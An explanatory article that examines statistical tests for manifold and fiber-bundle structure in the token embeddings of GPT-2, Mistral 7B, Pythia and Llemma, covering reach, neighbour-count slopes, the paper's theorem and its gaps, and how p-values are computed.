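# Statistical tests for manifold and fiber-bundle structure in language model token embeddings

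## What does it mean for token embeddings to lie on a manifold or a fiber bundle?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or another symbol. The model cannot compute with letters, so it stores a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. An embedding of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the embeddings of the whole vocabulary form a cloud of points in that space. Researchers often assume that this cloud lies on a smooth shape, much as the positions of ships at sea lie on the surface of the globe. The assumed shape is a manifold or, a little more generally, a fiber bundle.

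Statistical tests can check that assumption one token at a time. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) ran three such tests on the public embeddings of GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llemma 7B. In each model they found tokens around which the embeddings either lack the assumed smooth structure or curve more sharply than the tests allow.

### From text to a cloud of points

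Developers fix the list of tokens before they train a model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-2 using byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly joins frequent neighbours into longer units. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. OpenAI blocked joins between letters and punctuation so that "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" would not each take up a place in the vocabulary, but it allowed spaces to join with letters. As a result, a word with a space in front of it and the same letters inside a longer word can be two tokens with two embeddings. The finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

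The token embeddings are the rows of the input embedding matrix, which has one column for each coordinate. Robinson and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 model, whose matrix has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, or about 38.6 million entries. For Mistral 7B, they count 32,016 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, or about 131 million entries.

| Model | Tokens | Dimensions | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
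| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 4,096 | 12 |

Training sets the numbers in the matrix, along with the rest of the model, and they don't change afterwards. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "bank" is one point whether the text is about rivers or money. Only the later layers of the model take the surrounding words into account. The tests use only the distances between the token embeddings in this matrix, about 1.26 billion distances for GPT-2.

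Tens of thousands of token embeddings are too few to fill the space they lie in. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 coordinates, each of which is positive or negative (leaving zero aside). Just 16 coordinates allow 65,536 patterns of signs, which is more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so even in 16 dimensions some patterns would have no token. The embeddings may still form a shape within the space.

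### Manifolds and singular points

A manifold is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that looks like ordinary flat space of some dimension. More exactly, there is a one-to-one map between the neighbourhood and a piece of flat space, continuous in both directions. The surface of a sphere, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold even though it sits in three-dimensional space, because a cartographer can flatten any small enough patch of it onto a page without tearing it, and a position on the page takes two numbers. For a smooth manifold, the map must also have derivatives, and the surface must have a tangent plane at every point, which rules out creases and spikes. Each connected piece of a manifold has the same dimension at every point.

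A strip of paper is almost a manifold in this sense. A point in the middle has a small disc of paper around it, but a point on the edge has only half a disc. Mathematicians call a space that allows such edge points a manifold with boundary. A sphere has no edge, so it has no boundary.

A lollipop made of a hollow sphere and an infinitely thin stick is not a manifold. Points on the stick have one-dimensional neighbourhoods and points on the sphere have two-dimensional ones, but the point where they meet has neither. Removing that point from a small neighbourhood around it leaves two pieces, a bit of stick and a disc with a hole in it. Removing a point from a disc leaves one piece, and removing a point from the middle of a line leaves two bits of line, so the neighbourhood was neither a disc nor a line. A point where a space fails to be a manifold is called a singularity, and this one is caused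 by a change of dimension.

Robinson and colleagues name two other ways a space can fail to be a smooth manifold. At a pinch point, a surface narrows to a single point and widens again, as at the links in a chain of sausages. At a cusp, the space comes to a sharp, exposed point, like the tip of a thorn. A cusp is a milder failure because a continuous map can still match the surface around it to a flat disc. But the surface has no tangent plane at the cusp, so it isn't a smooth manifold, which is the kind that matters for these tests.

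Vocabularies might well have such points. One proposed example is a token with several meanings or two grammatical roles, which could sit where differently shaped regions of the cloud meet.

### Fiber bundles

The strip of paper is also an example of a fiber bundle. A map sends each point of the strip straight across to the long line down its middle. The points that land on the same spot form a short segment across the strip. The line is the base space, each segment is a fiber, and the strip is locally a product of the two, so one number gives a point's position along the line and another gives its position along the fiber.

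Robinson and colleagues define a fiber bundle in general as a map p from a space T onto a base space S whose Jacobian matrix (the table of its partial derivatives) has rank equal to the dimension of S at every point of T. For the strip, p takes the point (x, y) to x. Its Jacobian is the single row (1, 0), which has rank 1, the same as the dimension of the line, so the condition holds everywhere. Such a map is properly called a fibered manifold, and they write "fiber bundle" for short. A textbook fiber bundle must also have fibers that match their neighbours. If one point is removed from the middle of the strip, the fiber through it splits into two parts and no longer matches its neighbours, but the rank condition still holds.

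A fiber bundle suits data that vary on two scales. A cloud of points sampled from the strip looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional at distances much greater than the strip's width. The base describes the large variation and the fiber describes the small variation. Robinson and colleagues therefore interpret a violation of the fiber bundle hypothesis as a dependence between the large-scale and small-scale variation around a token. In a fiber bundle, the apparent dimension around a point can fall with distance, as it does on the strip, but it cannot rise. It does rise on the lollipop, where the surroundings of a point on the stick near the sweet look one-dimensional at first and two-dimensional further out. The tests use this constraint by measuring how fast a token's number of neighbours grows with the radius.

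Every manifold is also a fiber bundle, with itself as the base and single points as the fibers, so ruling out a fiber bundle around a token also rules out a manifold. Ruling out a manifold does not rule out a fiber bundle, since the strip is a fiber bundle but not a manifold without boundary. Neither a manifold nor a fiber bundle can contain a singular point, because in the theorem behind the tests the space T is itself a manifold, possibly with a boundary.

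### The manifold hypothesis

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) uses the term "manifold hypothesis" for the idea that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Physical constraints make this plausible for some kinds of data. Photographs of one object may have a million pixels each, but if only the lighting and camera angle change, a few numbers are enough to describe how the photographs differ. The paper also cites a study of three-by-three-pixel image patches, which are points in nine dimensions. The patches lay close to a two-dimensional manifold, a closed surface called the Klein bottle.

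Others state the hypothesis differently. Robinson and colleagues take it to mean that the data concentrate near a manifold without boundary that has low curvature, which emphasizes gentle bending rather than low dimension. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, consider a single manifold less likely for real data and test for a set of several instead. This matters for token embeddings because they could form several smooth pieces with different dimensions. They would then violate the single-manifold hypothesis, even though the embeddings around any token well inside one piece would still fit a manifold.

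Much practical work relies on the manifold hypothesis. Dimension reduction, for example, replaces points that have hundreds of coordinates with points that have two or three, usually to plot them. One popular method, *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), assumes that the data lie on a manifold and are spread evenly over it. On such a manifold, a ball containing a point's k nearest neighbours should have the same volume everywhere. UMAP therefore rescales the distances around each point by the distance to its k-th neighbour, combines the resulting local neighbourhoods into one weighted network, and looks for a low-dimensional layout whose network matches. The paper includes a map of three million word vectors, which are very similar to token embeddings.

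UMAP produces a plot whether or not its manifold assumption holds. McInnes and colleagues warn that it can find manifold structure in pure noise, and they left the detection of such spurious structure to later research. *The Information Geometry of UMAP* (2023) notes that UMAP also produces a plot when the data violate its assumption of even spread. In one of the paper's examples, an uneven sample looks like a surface in ordinary projection but essentially like a curve in UMAP. A successful UMAP plot of a vocabulary is therefore not evidence that its token embeddings lie on a manifold.

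Theoretical work also relies on the hypothesis. Estimating a single dimension for an embedding assumes that its dimension is the same throughout. Robinson and colleagues add that many attempts to explain language models as dynamical systems, in which a state moves smoothly through a space, depend on assuming that the space of tokens is a manifold. Uses of geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path within the shape, also depend on this assumption, because the distance can change wildly between nearby points if the shape has junctions or sharp bends.

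### Why a finite cloud always fits, and what reach adds

Taken literally, the manifold hypothesis is true of every vocabulary, because any finite set of points is a manifold of dimension zero, with each point isolated from the others. A smooth curve can also pass through all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 in any order, provided it may twist as much as it likes. Even the lollipop can be approximated by a manifold. Replacing its stick with a very thin closed tube, blended smoothly into the sweet, gives a two-dimensional manifold without boundary that passes very close to every point. No finite sample, measured with finite precision, could exclude all such surfaces. Strictly speaking, a vocabulary has no shape beyond its list of points, and the smooth space behind it is an idealisation. Robinson and colleagues use the letter T for both the finite set of tokens and the continuous space from which the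 tokens would be a sample.

A sensible fit differs from an absurd one in how sharply the manifold has to bend, which is usually measured by its reach. The reach of a shape is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the shape has a unique nearest point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach. A sphere of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally far from every point of the surface. A sheet of paper curled until its edges are a millimetre apart has a reach of at most half a millimetre, however gentle the curl, because a point midway across the gap is equally close to both edges. A small reach therefore means that the shape bends sharply or that parts far apart along it nearly touch. The reach is zero at a corner or at the junction of the lollipop.

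Fefferman and colleagues quote Herbert Federer's formula for reach, which uses only points and tangent planes. For two points a and b on the shape, the formula divides twice the distance from b to the tangent plane at a by the squared distance between a and b. The largest value of this quotient over all pairs is one divided by the reach. On a circle of radius R, a point at distance c from a lies c²/(2R) from the tangent line at a, so the quotient is always 1/R and the reach is R.

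With a bound on reach, data can contradict the manifold hypothesis. The test of Fefferman and colleagues fixes in advance a dimension d, a largest volume V, a smallest reach τ and a tolerance ε for the mean squared distance between data and manifold. Their algorithm then reports either that some manifold fits under slightly looser limits or that none fits under slightly stricter ones. Both can be true at once, in which case either answer counts as correct. The required sample size does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, which helps with embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, but it depends heavily on reach. It includes a term V/τᵈ, so halving the reach multiplies that term by 4 for a surface and by more than 16,000 for a manifold of dimension 14. It also grows with 1/ε², which is 10,000 at a tolerance of 0.01. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real vocabulary has far too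 few tokens for them except with simple shapes. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) takes the same approach to shapes defined by polynomial equations. It limits the dimension, the degree of the equations and a condition number, and again certifies a fit only under looser limits.

Robinson and colleagues object that the 2013 test is unusable in practice because Fefferman and colleagues never give the values of key constants. The 2013 test also gives a single result for a whole point cloud, while Robinson and colleagues test the neighbourhood of each token, so they can identify the tokens where the fit fails.

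Robinson and colleagues still need a value for the reach, because their hypotheses concern only distances below it. *Effective Estimation of the Dimensions of a Manifold from Random Samples* (2022) remarks that in practice "one has little clue" what the reach of an underlying manifold could be. They chose theirs by inspecting plots of neighbour counts against radius for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a genuine manifold that bends sharply near a token can fail the test.

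Reach also explains the use of fiber bundles. A flat strip one millimetre wide has infinite reach, because every outside point has a unique nearest point on it. A surface without boundary has no edges, so to be that narrow it must close up into a tube, which has a reach of at most half a millimetre. A cloud that looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional further out is therefore incompatible with a gently bending manifold without boundary, but a gently bending fiber bundle can account for it.

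### What a rejection says, and what its absence does not

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement being tested. Here it is that the cloud around a given token is a sample from a manifold, or from a fiber bundle, whose reach is at least the chosen value. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the actual data. The researcher fixes a significance level before looking at the data and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below that level. Robinson and colleagues use one in a thousand. For comparison, a fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so in a test for bias toward heads, ten straight heads would be just enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on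 how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with.

Suppose instead that the coin shows six heads in ten flips. A fair coin gives at least six heads about 38 per cent of the time, so the test does not reject fairness. But a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time would also typically give this result, and ten flips are too few to tell the two coins apart. The 2022 work on dimension estimates gives a geometric example. It tested whether a data set of dimension 1 could have dimension 2. The estimate was 1.59, which rounds to 2, so the test did not reject the false hypothesis, a mistake statisticians call a type II error.

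Robinson and colleagues say in their abstract that a failure to reject is uninformative. They give the example of the token "#" in GPT-2, for which none of the tests rejects, though this does not show that the neighborhood of "#" is a manifold or a fiber bundle. The same holds for every other token without a rejection, and these are the great majority in every model. Rejections are the only positive evidence the method can produce. Robinson and colleagues interpret a rejection as an irregularity, which can be either a singularity or high curvature near the token, and the tests cannot distinguish between the two.

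The paper's central claim is that all four models have irregularities at a few dozen tokens each, and that the space of tokens is therefore "not a fiber bundle and hence also not a manifold". That conclusion is too strong as it stands, because some manifold fits any finite set of points. The method can support the version in the discussion section, which is that the space around these tokens cannot be a manifold with large reach and, in three of the four models, cannot be a fiber bundle with large reach either. The abstract also claims that if two prompts mean the same thing and one contains a flagged token, the answer to that one will probably be less stable. The tests use only distances within the embedding matrix, not prompts or answers, so this second claim needs a separate argument about what the rest of the model does with an irregular token.

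## How does counting a token's neighbours reveal local dimension?

The number of neighbours within a given distance of a point grows faster in spaces of higher dimension. Along a row of evenly spaced trees, doubling the distance doubles the number of trees within it. In an orchard that extends in every direction, it roughly quadruples the number. Robinson and colleagues use this growth rate to measure the dimension around each token, and they treat certain changes in the rate as evidence against a manifold or a fiber bundle. The link between growth rate and dimension is well established, but the evidence against these structures is weaker, because the rate can change in the same way on some smooth spaces.

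### The volume of a small ball

A ball of radius r in flat d-dimensional space has volume K rᵈ, where K depends only on d. On a line the ball is a segment of length 2r, in a plane it is a disc of area πr², and in ordinary space it is a solid ball of volume (4/3)πr³. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log V = log K + d log r,

so a plot of log volume against log radius is a straight line with slope d. Two measurements are enough to find the dimension. If the volume grows eightfold when the radius doubles, d is 3, because 2³ = 8.

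On a curved manifold the same law holds approximately, and the approximation improves as the ball shrinks. Alfred Gray worked out the correction in 1974. Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, write the result as

V = K rᵈ (1 − Ric · r² / (6(d + 2)) + …),

where Ric is the scalar curvature at the centre of the ball, which is zero in flat space and 2/R² on the surface of a sphere of radius R. On that sphere, a disc with a radius of R/10 has an area only 0.08 per cent smaller than it would have in the plane. Gray and Vanhecke later studied a converse, the conjecture that a manifold must be flat if all its small balls have exactly the flat volume.

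Gray's formula uses distances measured along the manifold, but the tests use straight-line distances through the embedding space, which changes the correction. On a sphere, the area within straight-line distance r of a point is exactly πr² until the ball contains the whole sphere, so the slope stays at 2 and curvature has no effect. On a circle of radius R, the length of curve within straight-line distance r is 4R arcsin(r/2R), which grows slightly faster than in proportion to r. The slope rises from 1 for tiny balls to 1.02 at r = R/2 and 1.10 at r = R, which is the circle's reach. A smooth curve with no boundary can therefore show a small increase in slope at distances below its reach.

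### From volume to a count of tokens

A vocabulary is a list of points, so it has no volume. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), which preceded the tests, assigns each token the same small volume, M, so the volume of a ball is M times the number of tokens in it. Because M is the same for every ball, it adds a constant to the logarithm of the volume, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope can therefore be found without knowing M, provided that the tokens are spread evenly, which may not be true of real vocabularies.

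The local dimension at a token can be estimated by sorting all the other tokens by their distance from it. If the i-th nearest neighbour lies at distance rᵢ, it gives the point (log rᵢ, log i), and the slope of the best-fitting line through these points is the estimated dimension. The first few neighbours give noisy estimates because adding or removing one token changes the count a lot, while estimates from the most distant ones are affected by curvature and other parts of the cloud. Robinson, Dey and Sweet therefore fitted the line to a band of neighbours in the middle, and found that the right band "depends delicately" on the curve the points form.

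The estimated dimension at a point depends on the band of neighbours used, as an example from Curry and colleagues shows. They trained an agent to collect coins in a simple video game while avoiding spotlights, then applied the method to about 4,500 images from play, which the agent's network turns into points. When they used neighbours at distances between 40 and 60, the estimated dimensions ran from 6 to 45. When they used the 50th to 90th nearest neighbours, almost no image had an estimated dimension above 21. Both estimates put the largest group of images between 6 and 10.

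For token embeddings, that range is narrow. Robinson and colleagues estimate a slope of about 53 around the token "#" in GPT-2. At that slope, the number of neighbours grows from 10 to 1,000 while the radius grows by 9 per cent. If the line continued, the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would lie within 1.23 times the distance to the nearest neighbour. The law describes balls that are small compared with the space around them, but a ball around "#" with enough tokens for a stable estimate is nearly as wide as one that would hold the whole vocabulary.

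### The strip

The long strip of paper from the previous section shows what a fiber bundle does to the slope. Let the strip have half-width h, and take a point on its midline. A disc around the point lies entirely on the paper until r = h, so its area is πr² and the slope is 2. Beyond that the disc sticks out on both sides, and the area of paper inside it is

A = 2h√(r² − h²) + 2r² arcsin(h/r).

The slope of log A against log r falls to 1.50 at r = 1.1h, 1.09 at r = 2h and 1.01 at r = 5h. When r is much larger than h, the paper inside the disc is nearly a rectangle of length 2r and width 2h. Its area is about 4hr, which is proportional to r, so the slope is close to 1.

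As r grows, a disc centred off the midline crosses the nearer edge of the strip before the farther one. Robinson and colleagues mark both crossings on a diagram of the strip, one as a sharp corner in the curve and the other as a subtle corner. The slope is 2 before both corners and approaches 1 as r grows without limit. They also sampled random points from a strip, and the counts closely followed the theoretical curve.

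Each data point can be thought of as a signal plus some noise, where the position along the strip is the signal and the position across it is the noise. The slope at small radii gives the number of signal and noise dimensions combined, while the slope at large radii gives only the number of signal dimensions. The noise can vary from place to place, but if its number of dimensions changes, the space is no longer a fiber bundle. The tests aim to detect that change.

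### Theorem 1

The general statement is Theorem 1 of Robinson and colleagues. It concerns a fiber bundle p from T to S in the sense defined earlier, where T may have a boundary, has finite volume and is compact, which for a shape in ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its edges. T lies smoothly in the embedding space with reach τ. Let t be the dimension of T and s the dimension of S, and let V(r) be the volume of the part of T within distance r of a chosen point. According to the theorem, the point has a radius ρ, no larger than τ, such that for small r

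- V(r) = O(rᵗ) when r is at most ρ, and
- V(r) = V(ρ) + O((r − ρ)ˢ) when r is larger than ρ.

O(rᵗ) means a quantity that is at most some constant times rᵗ. For the strip, t is 2, s is 1 and ρ is the distance to the nearest edge. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the curve on logarithmic axes consists of straight pieces whose slopes are the dimensions of T and S, and that the slope must decrease as the radius grows.

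Their proof has three steps. First, T is a smooth manifold, so Gray's formula gives a volume proportional to rᵗ for balls much smaller than the reach. Second, they define ρ as the largest radius at which the ball around the point lies entirely inside T. They use the compactness of T to show that ρ is never zero, and the tubular neighbourhood theorem to show that it is smaller than the reach. Third, for balls of radius greater than ρ, they replace the part of T inside the ball with all the fibers it touches. This can only increase the volume, and the total volume of these fibers is at most a constant times rˢ, because they stand on a patch of S whose width is proportional to r. On the strip, the part inside a disc of radius r fits into a rectangle of length 2r, so its area is at most 2r times the strip's width. They then "recenter" the rˢ bound on ρ to obtain the second case.

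The second step doesn't work as written. A ball in GPT-2's embedding space has 768 dimensions, so if T has only 14 dimensions, no ball of positive radius fits inside it, just as no solid ball fits inside a sheet of paper. The definition makes sense if ρ is the distance to the boundary of T, but that distance is zero for points on the boundary, and it can exceed the reach. For example, the curled sheet of paper from the previous section has a reach of at most half a millimetre, while a point in the middle of it may be several centimetres from either edge.

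Recentering is a more serious gap. A limit on the total volume is not a limit on how fast the volume grows just after ρ. Curry and colleagues illustrate fiber bundles with a thickened surface, whose base is two-dimensional and whose fibers are short segments. If the surface is flat, this is a slab, and for a point midway through a slab of half-thickness h the volume beyond r = h is

V = 2πhr² − (2/3)πh³.

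Just past h, this grows by about 4πh²(r − h). The theorem allows growth of at most a constant times (r − h)², which is far smaller when r is close to h, so the second case is false there. The strip does not have this problem because its base has dimension 1, where a bound proportional to r − h is correct.

The stated formula also does not support the conclusion drawn from it, because an upper bound does not determine a slope. For example, a volume that grows like r³ is also O(r²) for small r. Gray's formula does determine the slope for small balls because it is an equality. If the second case is also read as an equality, with V(r) equal to V(ρ) plus a constant times (r − ρ)ˢ, then for s of 2 or more the slope drops to zero at ρ and increases afterwards. The tests would count that increase as a violation, even though it follows from the theorem's own formula. By contrast, the actual slab's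 slope beyond h is 2/(1 − h²/(3r²)), which falls smoothly from 3 at the surface of the slab to 2.18 at r = 2h and approaches 2.

Robinson and colleagues note that the second case appears only if both r and ρ are small enough, and they report that both cases seem to hold often in their data. The tests take two rules from the theorem. Around a token in a manifold without boundary, the slope should stay constant, so a change in either direction counts against the manifold hypothesis. Around a token in a fiber bundle, the slope may fall but not rise, so only an increase counts against the fiber bundle hypothesis. The second rule could still be true even if its proof is flawed, so it needs a separate test.

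### A smooth space on which the slope rises

A half-plane is a flat sheet that extends without limit in every direction except one, where it ends in a straight edge. It is a manifold with boundary, and therefore a fiber bundle, and like the strip it has infinite reach. By the second rule, the slope around a point on it should never increase.

Take a point at distance δ from the edge. Up to r = δ the disc around it is complete and the slope is 2. Beyond δ the edge cuts off part of the disc. If φ is the angle whose cosine is δ/r, the remaining area is r²(π − φ + sin φ cos φ), and the slope is

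2 / (1 + sin φ cos φ / (π − φ)).

The slope falls to a minimum of 1.64 at about r = 1.6δ and then rises, reaching 1.89 at r = 10δ. It approaches 2 as r grows because, when r is much larger than δ, the point is practically on the edge and the disc is practically a half-disc, with area πr²/2.

The table compares the half-plane with two points on a strip. The first lies on the midline, and the second lies ten times as far from one edge as from the other.

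| Radius, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest edge | Midline of a strip | Half-plane | Strip, near one edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.6 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.09 |

The last column shows that the strip, the standard example of a fiber bundle, breaks the second rule at points near an edge. Until the disc reaches the farther edge, it overlaps the strip exactly as it would overlap a half-plane. The slope rises at some radius for every point whose farther edge is more than about 1.6 times as far away as its nearer one. These points make up about 77 per cent of the strip. The rise is often slight, but it is at least 0.1 for 44 per cent of the strip.

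Theorem 1 requires a compact space, which a half-plane is not, but a very large flat disc is compact and also has infinite reach. Around a point near the disc's rim, the slope follows the half-plane's until the ball is large enough for the rim's curve to affect the count. A cloud of embeddings with such an edge could therefore produce increases in slope without any singular point or sharp bending.

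This affects how to read a particular pattern, a fall in slope followed by a rise. Curry and colleagues found it in the curves of four of the eight game images they plotted. They took it as a violation of the fiber bundle hypothesis and suggested that those images lie on "flares", thin parts that jut out of a thicker bulk. Robinson and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with the token "$" in GPT-2. Its curve changes slope at a radius of 3.8, which they count against a manifold only, and again at 4.0, which they count against a fiber bundle as well. The p-value for "$" is not low enough for a rejection at their threshold. Either a flare or an ordinary edge could cause the pattern, so the order of the changes is not enough to determine which one is present.

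The size of the change in slope can help. In three dimensions, a flat edge lowers the slope by at most 0.33 before it recovers, and this maximum shrinks towards 0.29 as the number of dimensions grows. Around a token with a slope of several dozen, the recovery from one flat edge would therefore change the slope by about one per cent or less, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred neighbours. Several edges together lower the slope more. In the corner of a sheet, at equal distances from two perpendicular edges, it falls from 2 to 1.22 before it recovers. Rounding the corner slightly would make the boundary smooth and hardly change these numbers.

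### What the slope can still show

For a flat product of a base and a fiber, the slope at the two extremes is as Robinson and colleagues describe. A ball that doesn't reach the boundary contains a complete piece of T, so its volume grows with the total dimension. A ball much wider than the fibers contains nearly whole fibers over a ball in the base, so its volume is about the volume of one fiber times K rˢ and grows with the base dimension. Between these extremes, the slope at the midpoint of the strip or the slab only falls as the radius grows. This version of the second rule holds, but it requires the token to be well inside the space. Such tokens are rare in many dimensions, because most of a region's volume lies near its surface. In a ball of 20 dimensions, 88 per cent of the volume is within a tenth of the radius from the edge.

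A real change of dimension can increase the slope far more than a single straight edge can. For example, a long thin stick might stand upright on a large flat sheet, with tokens spread evenly along the stick and over the sheet. For a token on the stick at height D, the slope is 1 while r is less than D, because the ball contains only stick. Once r exceeds D, the ball also takes in tokens from the sheet. If a length D of stick holds as many tokens as a square of side D on the sheet, the slope jumps from 1 to 3.6 at r = D, then settles towards 2. This peak is higher than the dimension of either the stick or the sheet, so the slope just after a jump should not be read as a dimension. A straight edge on a flat sheet never takes the slope above 2, and the edge of a round hole takes it to 2.67 at most.

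The slopes also don't determine what kind of singular space led to a rejection. Curry and colleagues prove that almost any sequence of whole-number slopes, rising and falling in any order, occurs around some point of a stratified space, a space assembled from manifolds of different dimensions. But many different spaces can have the same curve.

The size of the increase would therefore be informative for the tokens that Robinson and colleagues flag. One gently curving edge could easily explain an increase of a fraction of a dimension, but an increase of many dimensions would be hard to explain that way. Their list of fiber bundle rejections gives the token, range of radii and p-value for each rejection, but not the slopes before and after the change. A p-value measures how clearly an increase stands out from the scatter of the points, so a small increase along a very straight curve can have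 a lower p-value than a large one along a ragged curve.

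## How do the tests turn neighbour counts into p-values?

For each token, a t-test checks whether the curve of neighbour count against radius bends more than chance would produce. In the flowchart by Robinson and colleagues, the program measures the distances between all the tokens, sorts them for each token, and keeps only the v_min-th to v_max-th neighbours. It then estimates a slope at each of these neighbours from three points, runs t-tests on the slopes in adjacent windows, and corrects the p-values for the number of tests. The t-test assumes that the slopes are independent and have a finite variance, which may not be true of slopes estimated this way.

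### From distances to slopes

The distance matrix lists the straight-line distance between every pair of tokens. For GPT-2 it has about 2.5 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Computing it took Robinson and colleagues about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor without a graphics card, and the later steps took a few minutes.

Each row of the table holds one token's distances to all the others. Sorting the row gives the radii r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, where a ball of radius rᵢ contains i neighbours. The program then drops every neighbour outside the range from v_min to v_max. The v stands for volume, because the number of neighbours is used as the ball's volume.

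The tests use a range of neighbour counts rather than a range of radii, even though the hypotheses concern distances. Curry and colleagues tried both on their game images. With fixed radii, some images had too few neighbours to fit a line, whereas a range of counts gives every point the same amount of data. However, a range of counts does not limit the radius. The tests are meaningful only at distances below the reach, and in a sparse part of the vocabulary the v_max-th neighbour could be further away than that.

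The slope at the i-th neighbour comes from that neighbour and the ones on either side of it. In its simplest form it is

(log(i + 1) − log(i − 1)) / (log rᵢ₊₁ − log rᵢ₋₁).

For example, the slope at the 100th neighbour uses the distances to the 99th and 101st. If the true slope is 53, as it is for "#" in GPT-2, and the 100th neighbour is 3.9 units away, those two distances will typically differ by only about 0.0015 units, which makes the calculated slope very noisy. But the program calculates a slope for every neighbour in the range, so it can look for a change partway along the curve. Curry and colleagues estimated dimension by fitting a single line through the whole range, which averages out any change. They looked for changes of slope by eye, on plots of eight images, and calculated no p-values.

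### From slopes to p-values

The program compares the slopes in one window with the slopes in the next, then slides both windows outward by one slope and compares again. Suppose the range runs from the 50th to the 90th neighbour, as it did for the single lines of Curry and colleagues, and each window holds ten slopes. The 41 neighbours give 39 three-point slopes. The program first compares slopes 1 to 10 with slopes 11 to 20, then slopes 2 to 11 with slopes 12 to 21, and so on, for a total of 20 comparisons.

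Each comparison is a two-sample t-test. It divides the difference between the two windows' average slopes by the difference that chance would typically produce, estimated from the scatter within the windows. If the slopes average 50 in one window and 60 in the next, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, the p-value is about 0.04 with ten slopes per window and just under 0.001 with 25. The same change in slope can therefore pass or fail depending on the length of the windows.

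With 20 comparisons at a token, the smallest p-value will often be low by chance. The Holm-Bonferroni correction allows for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with the significance level divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with the level divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is too large. At a level of 0.001 with 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00005. One significant comparison is enough to flag a token, so flagging depends only on the smallest p-value, for which the procedure is the same as the simpler Bonferroni correction. The tests overlap because each pair of windows shares most of its slopes with the next pair. The correction remains valid despite this overlap, provided the individual p-values are valid.

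Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing, which could mean a correction over the comparisons at one token or over those in the whole vocabulary. With 20 comparisons per token, GPT-2 has about a million comparisons, so the threshold for the smallest p-value would be 0.00005 under the first correction and about 0.000000001 under the second. A flagged token is much stronger evidence under the second correction.

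### Two hypotheses, three tests

Under the two null hypotheses described earlier, the embeddings near the token are sampled from either a manifold without boundary or a fiber bundle, with a reach of at least the estimated value in both cases. A significant change in slope between the windows, in either direction, rejects the manifold hypothesis, while only a significant increase rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis.

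There are three tests for the two hypotheses because the fiber bundle hypothesis is tested on two ranges of neighbour counts, one close to the token and one further out. The idea is that a fiber bundle shows its total dimension at small radii and the dimension of its base at large ones. Robinson and colleagues report fiber bundle rejections separately for each range, but give a single list of manifold rejections for each model.

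Their tables suggest that the three tests share the same p-values. The tables list 23 rejections of the fiber bundle hypothesis across the four models, and all 23 tokens also appear among the manifold rejections. In 22 of the 23 cases, the fiber bundle p-value is the manifold p-value rounded up to one significant digit. For example, the GPT-2 token "Xan" has a manifold p-value of 0.0000000280 and a fiber bundle p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁸, and "wins" has 0.000781 and 8 × 10⁻⁴. The exception is the Mistral 7B token "НО", with 0.000567 and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

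A fiber bundle rejection therefore seems to be a manifold rejection in which the slope went up, with no additional statistical evidence. The program tests for a change in either direction, which makes the fiber bundle test a little stricter than it needs to be. A t-test for increases only would halve the p-value when the slope goes up, so a few more tokens would probably pass the threshold.

### Three tokens from GPT-2

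Robinson and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the GPT-2 tokens "#", "¢" and "$", chosen because "#" and "$" are important in many programming languages and "¢" is not. The curve for "#" is close to a straight line with a slope of about 53, so no test rejects. The curve for "¢" has one bend, at a radius of about 3.9. They count it against the manifold hypothesis but not the fiber bundle hypothesis, so the slope must fall there. The curve for "$" has the fall and later rise in slope described earlier, at radii of 3.8 and 4.0.

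These examples illustrate curve shapes, not significant results. Robinson and colleagues point out that all three tokens have p-values above 0.001, so none appears in the tables of rejections. When they write that "¢" shows a rejection of the manifold hypothesis, they are using a looser threshold than in their main results.

Increasing the radius from 3.8 to 4.0, a step of 5 per cent, would multiply the number of neighbours by about fifteen at the slope of "#". A curve that bends down and then up within this step can therefore involve hundreds of tokens. The bends are also almost four units from the token itself, and dozens of other tokens may be closer than that. The test assigns the p-value to the token at the centre of the ball, but the cause of the bend could be anywhere in the ball.

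### What a test for bends can find on simple shapes

Calculations on a few simple shapes show that a test for bends detects some irregular points better than others. Each shape has a point that could not occur on a smooth manifold without boundary.

The surface x² + y² = z⁸, with z ≥ 0, has a cusp at the origin. Its cross-section at height z is a circle of radius z⁴, so the surface becomes very thin as z approaches zero.

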